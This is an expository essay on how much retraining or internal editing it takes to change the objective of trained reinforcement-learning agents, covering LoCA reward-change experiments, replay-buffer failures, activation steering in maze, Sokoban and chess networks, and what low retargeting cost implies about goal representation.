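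Ellefsen and Torresen report that evolving the goal network took 5,000 episodes, 95% fewer than the original training, which took about 95,000. But they also state that each of the 5,000 evaluations tested the agent eight times. If each test was a full episode, evolving the network took 40,000 episodes, about 58% fewer than the original training. The new versions of the game changed its dynamics as well as its scoring, so neither figure measures the effect of changing the objective alone.

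The label "model-free" is therefore a poor guide to how much retraining an agent will need. Luo's DQN with a full memory never reached the threshold after its reward moved, while the Doom agent acts on new goal weights from its next move. Much of that difference comes from the Doom agent's earlier training on random goals, which a count of retraining omits if it starts when the objective changes. The label also covers networks that seem to have learned to plan internally.

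## Experiments that put planning and model-free agents through the same reward change

The experiments described so far used different games and different changes of objective for each kind of agent, so they can't show how much planning contributes. Van Seijen and colleagues designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to compare planning and model-free agents after the same change of reward. The planning agents learn a model of their environment from experience and use it to choose moves or to update their value estimates. One of them, MuZero, uses tree search, but most of the others do not.

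### A reward change seen in only one place

A LoCA environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The experimenter then cuts the reward at T1 to 1 and changes nothing else.

This reverses the best route from almost everywhere in van Seijen and colleagues' 25-by-4 gridworld. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 3%, so about 23 steps halve it. The agent should therefore head for T1 before the cut and T2 after it, unless that destination is at least 23 steps farther away than the other.

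The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains with the old rewards in the whole environment until it stops changing.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small area around T1. A one-way passage stops it from leaving this area except by reaching T1.
3. The agent trains with the new rewards in the whole environment.

Nobody tells the agent that the reward has changed. During phase 3, the experimenter regularly pauses training and runs test episodes that start roughly midway between the two terminals. The score is

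LoCA regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ_train,

where f_i is the share of episodes in test i that reach T2 within a time limit, and Δ_train is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests come every 500 steps and the shares are 0, then 0.5, then 1 from there on, the regret is 500 + 250 = 750 steps. An agent that reaches T2 every time from the first test onwards has a regret of 0.

The five-square corridor shows why it matters that the agent spends phase 2 near T1. Suppose the left exit gives a reward of 4, the right exit gives 2, γ is 0.9, and a one-way door stops the agent from moving right out of square 1. A trained agent goes left from every square. The left exit's reward then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in square 1. A Q-learning agent lowers its estimate for going left from square 1 from 4 to 1. Its estimate for going left from square 2 stays at 3.6, because it updates that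 estimate only after making that move. It therefore still goes left from every square when phase 3 begins.

An agent with an accurate model of the corridor can calculate that going left from square 2 to square 1 is now worth only 0.9, while going to the right exit is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46. It can switch to going right in squares 2 to 5 without first revisiting them. In Luo's game of Catch, by contrast, the agents kept playing the whole game after the reward moved, so they could recover through ordinary relearning.

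### Regret in a gridworld

Van Seijen and colleagues' strongest planning agent uses value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from the values of the states its actions lead to, until the values settle. A weaker version updates only the value of the current state after each move. The table gives regret in thousands of training steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | No earlier training | After phases 1 and 2 |
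|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full value iteration | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| … with a step size ten times smaller | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| … with five times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, one value update per move | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| … with ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa(0.95), model-free | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, model-free | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The extra states come from a random variable that has no effect on the game, which imitates an agent with a poor internal representation. Both the extra states and the smaller step size made value iteration much slower to learn the task from scratch, but neither affected its LoCA regret, because the first two phases gave it time to finish learning its model. Without earlier training, value iteration with the extra states scored about the same as Sarsa, so an ordinary learning curve would not have distinguished the two.

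An agent with a learned model can still struggle to adapt when its objective changes. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested models that predict where the agent will be several steps after a given action. The one-step model had a regret of 1.68, the two-step model 24.87 and the five-step model 34.77. The first two phases did not help the five-step model, which had a regret of 34.51 without them. When trained from scratch, however, it learned the task faster than the one-step model, which had a regret of 42.98 under the same condition.

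A two-step model learns the result of the chosen action followed by whatever the agent usually does next. In the corridor, the old policy always goes left, so after a move to the right from square 2, the agent nearly always steps back to square 2. In the learned model, moving right from squares 2, 3 or 4 therefore returns the agent to the square it started from, and planning finds no useful route to the right exit.

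Value iteration scored 0, but adapting still took computation, because the agent ran value iteration at every step. If each pass over the 100 squares carries a change one square further, it takes about 25 passes, or 2,500 updates, to carry it across the grid. The weaker agent made one update per move. Van Seijen and colleagues deliberately ignore computation, although they note that neuroscientists sometimes use decision time as a clue to how an animal is choosing. LoCA regret therefore measures only how much training an agent needs, and an agent can lower it by computing more. Value iteration plans without tree search, so these results do not measure how many simulations a program like AlphaZero would need.

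### MuZero on a hill

MuZero does search a tree, and van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. T1 is the top of the hill, and T2 is the bottom of the valley with the car almost at rest. Close to T1, every action pushes the car towards the top, which has the same effect as a one-way passage.

The researchers varied how much random noise MuZero mixed into its priors for the current position and how many steps ahead it trained its model to predict. The table gives LoCA regret in thousands of steps.

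| Noise in the priors | Model trained 3 steps ahead | Model trained 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.93 | 6.12 |
| 20% | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| 40% | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Sarsa had a regret of 7.30. Phase 3 lasted 40,000 steps, so an agent that never reached T2 would have scored about 40. MuZero's best setting clearly beat Sarsa, but the difference between its worst setting and Sarsa could be chance, since the standard errors were about 0.9 and 1.1. The comparison somewhat favours MuZero, because the researchers report six settings for it and one for Sarsa. With 60% noise or more, MuZero no longer learned the right policy.

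MuZero gained more from its earlier training than Sarsa did. In its best setting, the first two phases cut MuZero's regret from 15.21 to 2.24, a factor of about seven. Sarsa's regret fell from 12.55 to 7.30, a factor of less than two. MuZero was faster than Sarsa after useful earlier training, although it was slower without it, which suggests that it carried over something Sarsa could not.

MuZero used 50 simulations per move, and doubling this to 100 did not substantially change the results. This may be because reaching the terminals takes 80 to 120 steps, which is probably much farther than such a small tree reaches, so the search has to rely on the old value network. The result may not hold in games where a few more simulations would reach the end.

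### Why Wan and colleagues replaced the score with a verdict

Wan and colleagues kept the reward change and the one-way passage but rejected the regret score. In phase 2, an agent can improve its play elsewhere only by applying what it learns about the new reward to places it has not revisited. In phase 3 it revisits those places, and nearly any reinforcement learning agent can then adapt. Wan and colleagues therefore argue that a regret of 0 is informative, but that the size of a regret above 0 is weak evidence about planning, because a better representation or better exploration can also lower it.

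In the gridworld experiments, the agent that made one value update per move had a regret of 1.72, which rose to 15.67 when it had ten times as many states. Its planning routine stayed the same, but it went from doing much better than the standard Sarsa agent to doing slightly worse. Regret also depends on where the test episodes start and how long they may last. In an environment with random events, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong terminal state and so gets a regret above 0.

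Their version of the test compares the agent's average return with that of the best policy, in test episodes that usually start anywhere in the environment. An agent is adaptive if, given enough training, it gets close to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. The test does not classify an agent that never gets close in phase 1. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

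This is the better test of whether an agent plans with a learned model. But a pass-or-fail verdict treats regrets of 1.72 and 39.52 as the same failure, although the second is 23 times the first. The graded score still shows how much more training an agent needs to play well everywhere once it has seen the new reward in one place.

Whether an agent passes also depends on how close to the best return it must get and how long phase 2 lasts, both of which the experimenter has to choose. An agent can also pass without simulating the future. In the corridor, an agent that had stored successor features for one policy per exit could pass after a single visit to the left exit.

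Measuring how long the agent takes to adapt within phase 2 would keep some of the detail. An agent that never adapts in that phase would have no adaptation time, and agents that do adapt could not shorten theirs by exploring the rest of the environment. The time would still depend on how quickly the agent learns the new reward and discards the old one, but retargeting the agent requires both.

### Four ways for a planning agent to fail

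Wan and colleagues identify four reasons why an agent with a learned model may fail to adapt. They demonstrate two of these reasons with small agents in a gridworld where a quarter of the moves go in a random direction. Three planning agents, each making one value update per step, learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted in phase 2.

One failure comes from updating values only for the state the agent is in. During phase 2 this agent never leaves the area around T1, so its values everywhere else don't change. The successful agent updates a state chosen at random from the whole grid at each step, which gives each of the 100 squares about 500 updates over the 50,000 steps of phase 2. Both agents make the same number of updates, so the difference in their results comes from which states they update.

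Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's results. MuZero stores the value targets its search computed when it visited each position, and later trains its value network on them. Outside the area around T1, those targets still date from phase 1. Wan and colleagues inferred this explanation from how MuZero works and did not test it by changing the targets.

A planning agent can also fail because its model's predictions depend on the old policy, as in the corridor example. Wan and colleagues' third planning agent, which used a two-step model, failed for this reason. Both unsuccessful planning agents mostly moved back and forth during the tests and collected nothing. Sarsa did better than either because it still walked to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. The agent that has changed least can therefore score higher than others straight after a change of objective.

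The remaining two failures concern the replay memory, also called the replay buffer. Wan and colleagues found them in PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a model from images. PlaNet chooses each action by trying out many sequences of actions in its model. DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience generated by its model and uses that policy to act. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets and keep it there.

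Neither agent adapted in phase 2. When the agents kept their old experience, the buffer still contained many visits to T1 with a reward of 4. This old data interfered with learning the new reward, and DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at T1. Its performance stayed poor in phase 3, and much longer training did not stop it from going to the worse target.

When the reward changed, the researchers emptied the buffer and refilled it with 50 episodes of random play, and DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward for T1. But those episodes came only from the area around T1, and the model's reward predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong, a severe loss known as catastrophic forgetting. A small buffer causes this forgetting, while a large one keeps old data that prevents the model from learning the new reward for T1.

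More planning could not make up for this, because the reward model that scored every predicted step was wrong. After some runs got stuck in phase 1, Wan and colleagues increased PlaNet's planning to 25 rounds of 4,000 action sequences, each 50 steps long, or 5 million predicted steps per decision.

Wan and colleagues did build one agent that adapted, using a modified version of Dyna, a method in which an agent learns a model and uses its predictions to make extra value updates between real moves. An existing linear version of Dyna failed in Mountain Car because it planned from artificial inputs that did not match any real state. They changed it to plan from states it had visited, and it came close to the best return in phase 2, even when up to half of the moves had random effects.

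The successful agent avoids all four failures. It updates values across the environment and uses a one-step model that does not depend on the policy. It learns this model directly from new experience, so old rewards do not interfere. Each input affects only a few of the model's weights, which limits forgetting. The agent needs a large buffer, but the buffer stores only states to plan from, which do not go out of date when a reward changes. A version with neural networks failed, and with longer training its model forgot the reward at T2 entirely.

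### Forgetting only the old reward

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces LoFo, a replay buffer that avoids the choice between interference and forgetting. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest experience when it is full, whereas LoFo discards the oldest experience from the neighbourhood of the new one. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, while experience from distant places remains. To determine which states are nearby, the agent first moves at random and trains a small network to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other.

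With this buffer, the neural-network version of Dyna adapted in both Mountain Car and a small gridworld shown as an image. The buffer also stored far fewer moves, about 25,600 in the gridworld compared with 1.8 million for the best ordinary buffer.

In the same gridworld, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in phase 2 and then got worse. For a time, their buffers held enough new visits to T1 to outweigh the old ones and still held enough experience from elsewhere. If training had stopped then, the agents would have been judged adaptive.

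PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted with a LoFo buffer. Both train on sequences of moves, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues could not simply delete single moves from the middle of a sequence, and instead kept the moves and blanked out the outdated rewards. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, halfway between the old 4 and the new 1. With the LoFo buffer, it predicted about 1 and kept its estimate of the reward at T2.

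The failures Wan and colleagues found in these two agents were therefore largely due to poor memory management. The agents planned well enough once their models were right, at least in a task where the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require better planning. They tested only changes of reward, in environments that are easy to explore by random play, and they stress that LoCA is a tool for analysing one ability, not a general benchmark.

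*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that groups states by reward and whose model has a separate output for predicting rewards in each group. When the agent receives a reward that does not fit its model, it works out which group the state belongs to, clears the old data for that group, and retrains that group's output while the rest of the model stays frozen.

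In all four environments tested, agents with these partial models adapted much faster in phase 2 than agents with a LoFo buffer. The same was true in two harder versions of the test, one with random variation in the rewards and one in which the area around T1 also became slippery. Ordinary versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer failed again. Alver and colleagues had brought back a graded comparison, but only among agents that passed and only in the phase where Wan and colleagues' objection is weakest.

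The design suits the test unusually well. The agents consistently sorted states into three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else, which matches how LoCA arranges its rewards. In a board game, where the reward depends on the final position and the same move can lead to a win or a loss, it would be much harder to find one group of states whose reward had changed.

### Newer world models

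PlaNet, MuZero and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, and no published study appears to have run the LoCA test on a world model from 2025 or 2026. The failures above are therefore evidence only about those older designs. But some recent experiments with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, are relevant to why the failures occurred.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the figure's motors. Both interventions changed the dynamics, and the agent continued training in the whole environment. When its old experience stayed in the buffer, its average return remained stuck at 256 after the gravity change and 173 after the motor change. When all but the most recent 10,000 moves were discarded, it reached 459 and 467, respectively. Old data therefore still interferes with learning in DreamerV3.

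Keeping old data can work better than discarding it, however. When Yang increased gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept its old experience recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. These results come from one task, with three runs that all started from the same trained agent.

An accurate model may not be enough either. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small gridworld tasks in a row and kept all its experience. The agent's play on one of the earlier tasks collapsed in all three runs, although its model still distinguished rewarded moments from unrewarded ones as well as before. Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the policy on imagined play. DreamerV3's usual training method did not restore the skill in any run. Training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts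 restored it in all three, after 2,000 to 7,500 updates.

That recovery needed no further steps in the real environment, so a count of game steps would record no retraining. LoCA regret also leaves out updates made on imagined experience. For agents that learn this way, an experimenter should count updates as well as game steps. Nijjer's tasks kept their original rewards, though, so the experiment does not show whether imitation would work as well after a change of objective, when the old policy's imagined attempts may contain few successes to copy.

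Other recent studies begin without an objective, so the agent has no old one to unlearn. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), an agent learns a model from recorded moves that carry no rewards, and receives its goal only when it has to plan. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), people and AI models explore small grid environments without any reward and then attempt scored tasks in altered versions. The 517 human participants did better than the five AI models in every environment, but those models date from 2025.

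According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of this kind of research, the evidence is strongest for experiments in which the agent is told when the new phase begins and the reward then stays fixed. LoCA is harder in one respect, because the agent has to notice the change for itself. That makes sense as a test of learning, but retargeting a game agent need not include this difficulty, because whoever deliberately changes the objective knows when the change happens and what the new rewards are.

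## How large an internal change redirects a trained network

An engineer can also change a trained network without having it play more games, by overwriting some of its numbers. Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search would work this way. If the edit succeeds, the agent needs no retraining, and the question is how much of the network has to change.

### Three ways to count an edit

An engineer could overwrite either a network's weights, which stay the same from one move to the next, or its activations, which are the intermediate results it computes anew from each position. A change to a weight lasts until someone reverses it, but a program has to repeat a change to an activation every time the network runs. *Editing the Goal* (2026) describes a robotics experiment that altered a control network's activations at the word naming its goal and reapplied the alteration at every call.

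The simplest way to measure an internal change is to count the values it alters. In this count, changing a weight by 1% is equal to multiplying it by a thousand, so it helps to measure the size of the change as well.

One way to judge the size of an internal change is to compare it with how much the same values change on their own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, pushed two language models towards a different answer by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to their activations. Vectors the size of the natural change had little effect, and those that worked were 77 times that size in one model and 26 times in the other. An edit to one small part of a network may therefore push that part far outside its usual range.

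Another way is to measure how much the edit changes the agent's action probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and about 0.1 if the probability of one of two actions rises from 50% to a little over 70%.

The third count is the number of bits it takes to write the edit down. If the edit alters k of the network's n values and each new value takes b bits, the total is roughly

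log₂ C(n, k) + bk,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k values out of n. The first term says which values change, and the second says what they become. In the 21-stone game, for example, reversing the objective means correcting at least ten of the 21 entries in the table of moves. There are 352,716 ways to choose ten entries, so naming them takes about 18 bits. With 2 bits for each new move, the whole edit takes about 38 bits.

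The formula gives only an upper bound because it ignores patterns. For example, looking up the heap size minus one achieves the same result with a single small number.

### One activation in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues redirected an agent by changing a single activation. Other researchers had trained the agent, a model-free network with 3.5 million weights, to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

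About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that seemed to track the location of the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from a different maze. If the channels record only where the cheese is, the replacement should change the agent's move only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. They tried this in 200 mazes, at the square where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly track the cheese but also carry some other information.

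Mini and colleagues then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and kept it there while the agent moved. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and made each square the target in turn. The score for a square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path from the start, so a longer path does not by itself lower the score. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels.

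These scores make the agent's redirection seem more reliable than it was. If the agent makes each correct move with a probability of 0.647, it will complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability is 0.695. It may still reach the target after a detour.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits made the agent more likely to take the direct path to the target at every distance tested, but the agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right corner.

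Mini and colleagues also recorded the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so.

All of these edits rely on the network's earlier training to go to a marked place. Moving the mark changes the objective much less than reversing the rule for winning a board game does.

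### Five hundred weights in Craftax

The 2025 study inspired by Wentworth's proposal looked for a similar edit in a more complicated game. *Searching for Goals*, a fuller account of that study, describes a model-free agent with about 5 million weights, trained for 1 billion steps in Craftax. In this two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters.

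They first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but so did probes that received only the raw observation. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the next task obvious, so the first probes' accuracy was no evidence that the agent represented a goal. The researchers also tried using the probes' weights as steering vectors, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

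They had more success with the agent's own weights. For each new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, they fine-tuned the agent for 50 million steps with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. They then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its average reward over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the fine-tuned one. The penalty may partly explain why so few were needed, since ordinary fine-tuning might have spread the change over many more weights.

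The researchers attribute this to reflexes tied to particular goals, not to long-range reasoning that someone could redirect toward a new goal. On this reading, fine-tuning for coal strengthens habits that already help the agent gather coal. Each reward also seemed to have its own set of weights, so it is unclear whether the method could give the agent a goal it had not learned in training. The researchers call the evidence from these weights inconclusive because the weights might instead evaluate how well each action serves a goal.

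### The maze and Craftax edits in bits

The table applies the formula to both agents, with 32 bits for each new value.

| Edit | Values altered | Bits to say which | Bits for new values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maze activation | 1 of 32,768 | 15 | 32 | 47 |
| One activation in each of 11 maze channels | 11 of 32,768 | 140 | 352 | 492 |
| Smallest Craftax transplant | 500 of 5 million | about 7,400 | 16,000 | about 23,000 |
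| Largest Craftax transplant | 50,000 of 5 million | about 404,000 | 1.6 million | about 2 million |

The smallest Craftax edit takes about 500 times as many bits as the single maze activation. This ratio barely depends on the precision of the new values. Using 8 bits per value instead of 32 cuts both totals by about half.

The ratio is a poor guide to which agent is easier to retarget, however, because the two changes of objective are very different. A maze on a 25×25 grid has at most 625 squares, so fewer than 10 bits can specify any target, whereas a new reward in Craftax could depend on almost anything that happens in the game. The maze edit must also be applied at every move, while the Craftax edit is made only once.

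The formula also overstates the size of the edit to 11 maze channels, because all 11 activations take the same value and correspond to the same square. Listing the channels and giving their shared position and value only once takes about 91 bits instead of 492. If the channel and value are already fixed, as they are for channel 55, each new target takes only 8 bits to pick one of the grid's 256 positions.

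### Why a short edit can be hard to find

An edit to a network can be easy to describe but hard to find. An experimenter who knew that setting one activation to +5.5 would redirect the maze agent, but not which activation, would have 32,768 candidates to test. For the Craftax agent, the number of ways to choose 500 weights has more than 2,000 digits, so trying them all is impossible.

Fine-tuning makes the search feasible because each update indicates which way to move every weight. It still took 50 million steps per reward in Craftax, or 5% of the original training. Counting only the 500 copied weights would miss nearly all the work of retargeting the agent. The maze edit needed no further training, but Mini and colleagues had to inspect the channels by eye and tune the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze.

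The two methods also differ in whether work done for one objective can be reused for others. Once Mini and colleagues had found channel 55, they could aim the agent at any square without another search, although it didn't always get there. The Craftax researchers had to fine-tune their agent again for every new reward. Ten new rewards would take 500 million steps, half as many as the original training.

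A better search method can make an edit much easier to find. A common method is to record a network's activations during wanted and unwanted behaviour and use the difference as a steering vector. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show in *Policy Gradient Steering* why this can fail. They trained a small network to cross a gridworld by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer one. At the square where the routes separate, the network receives the same observation whichever route it is about to take, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. The activations differ only on later squares, after the agent has chosen.

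Their own method scores a few recorded episodes by the new preference and calculates how changing the activations would make the better-scoring actions more likely. This is the policy gradient used to train model-free agents, except that it produces a fixed vector to add to the activations instead of changing the weights.

| Method | Numbers in the edit | Bits, at 32 per number | Probability of the upper route |
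|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 43% |
| Policy gradient steering | 32 | 1,024 | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 15,488 | 83% |

Poupart and colleagues scaled both edits to a KL divergence of about 0.1, so both changed the agent's behaviour by about the same amount, but the steering vector used far fewer numbers. The bit counts leave out the positions because the experimenters chose these in advance. In a separate test, the method also worked with only one recorded path for each route. Finding an edit can therefore take little work when the new preference is simple and the experimenter can easily record examples of it. But both routes lead to the same exit, so this edit changed only how the agent reached its goal.

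### Sokoban agents that plan internally

The Craftax researchers found no planning to redirect, but others have found it in model-free agents that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents' networks have three layers that run three times per move and pass their activations on to the next move. These activations form a grid that matches the squares of the level.

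In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and in which direction, and did the same for the agent's own path. Unlike in Craftax, probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw level. The predicted moves formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network started building a blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

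When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, its internal plans became more accurate. During training, waiting began to help the agent solve more levels at about the same time as the plans appeared. Together, these results are good evidence that the agent plans, although its program contains no explicit search procedure.

To test whether the plans control the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they also added a vector for that route's direction until the agent or box had moved that way. Each vector changes 32 numbers.

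Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried more precise edits on difficult levels, using a network with 1.29 million weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read and edit the plan directly in individual channels, without probes.

| What the edit was meant to change | Study | Success rate |
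|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | Bush and colleagues | 98.8% |
| A box's route | Bush and colleagues | 80.6% |
| A box's direction, using a probe | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 82.5% |
| The next target, using a probe | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 13.2% |
| A box's direction, using channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 86.3% |
| The agent's next action, using channels | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 99.7% |

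The first two rows are for edits to the last layer. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of those levels. The two rates from 2024 are best cases, because they count an edit as successful if any available alternative works. The averages were 49.3% for a box's direction and 4.6% for the next target.

Edits that set the agent's next action are the most reliable in the table, but also the least like a change of objective. They can make the agent do almost anything, but the experimenter has to choose every move. Edits to the route last longer, but in the 2024 study, the edit Taufeeque and colleagues used to force a poor plan on the agent didn't change whatever produced the plan. When they stopped applying it, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead.

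The 2025 study also includes a lasting edit to the weights. The network had trained only on 10×10 levels and failed on a zigzag level when the grid was larger than 15×15, because its plans faded before they reached the box. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25×25. Larger multipliers sometimes made the plans unstable. The edit alters at least 55,000 weights, so the formula gives about 2 million bits, but a programmer can specify it with one multiplier and the names of a few groups of weights.

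None of these edits gave the agent a new objective, and *Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in this environment. Sokoban always rewards pushing boxes onto targets, so the agent has never learned to push them to any other kind of place. Reversing the objective would be a poor test, because the agent could avoid putting boxes on targets by standing still.

A better test would be to take the channels that respond to targets, activate them at an ordinary floor square, and see whether the agent pushes a box there. The edit would have to compete with the real targets, which remain in the network's input at every step.

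It is also unclear where in the network to edit the objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. The later study argues that the plan channels partly represent this themselves, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But the channels do not seem to record that longer routes are worse, although every step in training carried a small penalty. When the experimenters started the network with two partly built routes, both two squares from completion, it chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one. It normally takes short routes only because it finishes building them sooner.

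### Edits to chess networks

Poupart and colleagues also tested their method on Maia, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. They built one steering vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. The three vectors contain 1,152 numbers in total, compared with 663,552 for fine-tuning the same parts of the network. On new puzzles, a steering vector multiplied the probability of the right move by about 1.50 on average, and fine-tuning by about 1.47.

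With all three vectors active, the average factor rose to about 2.2, so each vector must also help with the other tactics, perhaps by making the network more willing to play forcing moves in general.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, edited the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. They tested the network without search and worked out which move it would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output was a quieter, worse move. When they steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

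The edit changed the network's play a lot, but the change served the old objective. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was already higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. The edit made its moves more consistent with those estimates.

No published edit appears to have reversed the objective of a chess or Go network. The smallest candidate edit would flip the sign of the value estimate, which changes a single bit once someone has found the right place. But this fails even in the game with five matches, and it would leave the old priors uncorrected.

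## What the cost shows about whether an agent represents a goal

Watching Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs win cannot show which of them represents winning, because they make the same moves. Changing the objective separates them. The argument from a low retargeting cost to a represented goal has four steps:

1. The agent plays competently for its old objective in many different positions.
2. A small change, which an engineer can write down from a description of the new objective, makes it play competently for the new one.
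3. The new objective needs different moves in many positions, and the agent finds them without practising each one.
4. One part of the agent therefore probably influences all those moves, and the contents of that part stand for the goal.

The converse is that an agent which has to relearn every position separately probably has no such part.

### Small changes that prove little

Some objectives are so alike that any agent could switch between them with little retraining, which is why the third step requires objectives that call for many different moves. A commenter on *Focus*, an essay about what it means for a system to have a goal, gives the example of a row of numbered states, in each of which an agent can go on to the next state or return to the start. Reaching state 500 and reaching state 501 call for different moves only in state 500. If an agent's moves are stored in a table of 1,000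 entries, changing one entry retargets the agent, although nothing in the table represents either goal.

The game with 21 stones is a harder test. Reversing the objective changes the winning move for at least ten heap sizes, yet a program that looks up the heap size minus one plays the reversed game perfectly from the old table. The number subtracted is the number of stones the program tries to leave its opponent, so if it subtracts five instead of one, it plays to leave exactly five. The altered program therefore contains a part that stands for its goal, but the engineer put it there. A small edit is good evidence about the original agent only if it changes a setting the agent already used.

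Trying several unrelated objectives helps tell these cases apart. Changing the subtracted number can set the objective to "leave exactly five stones" but not to "win in as few moves as possible". Minimax can pursue either objective, because a programmer can score finished games in any way.

Needing a lot of retraining is weaker evidence against a separable goal than needing little is for one. Any measured amount is only an upper bound on what the agent needs, and old data in a replay memory or a loss of plasticity can slow the retraining of any agent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a little retraining is enough to retarget 60% of agents that have a separable goal and 5% of agents that don't. Someone who started with even odds would be about 92% confident of a separable goal if a little retraining worked, and still about 30% confident if it didn't.

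### Rats that stop pressing a lever

Psychologists were using a similar argument decades ago. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and a control group an aversion to the other food. A common way to do this is to make a rat ill after it eats the food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

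In both experiments, which used a procedure called outcome devaluation, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats. Because no food came during the test, the rats could not learn from pressing that the lever now led to something they disliked. They had to combine their knowledge that pressing brought this food with their separately learned aversion to it. The difference can't be explained by illness reducing pressing in general, because later tests confirmed that the control rats' aversion was about as strong.

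A Q-learning agent would fail this test because it updates its value for pressing only after a press, so it would start the test pressing as often as before. Withholding the food serves the same purpose as the one-way passage in the LoCA test, which keeps an agent from relearning its old routes by practice.

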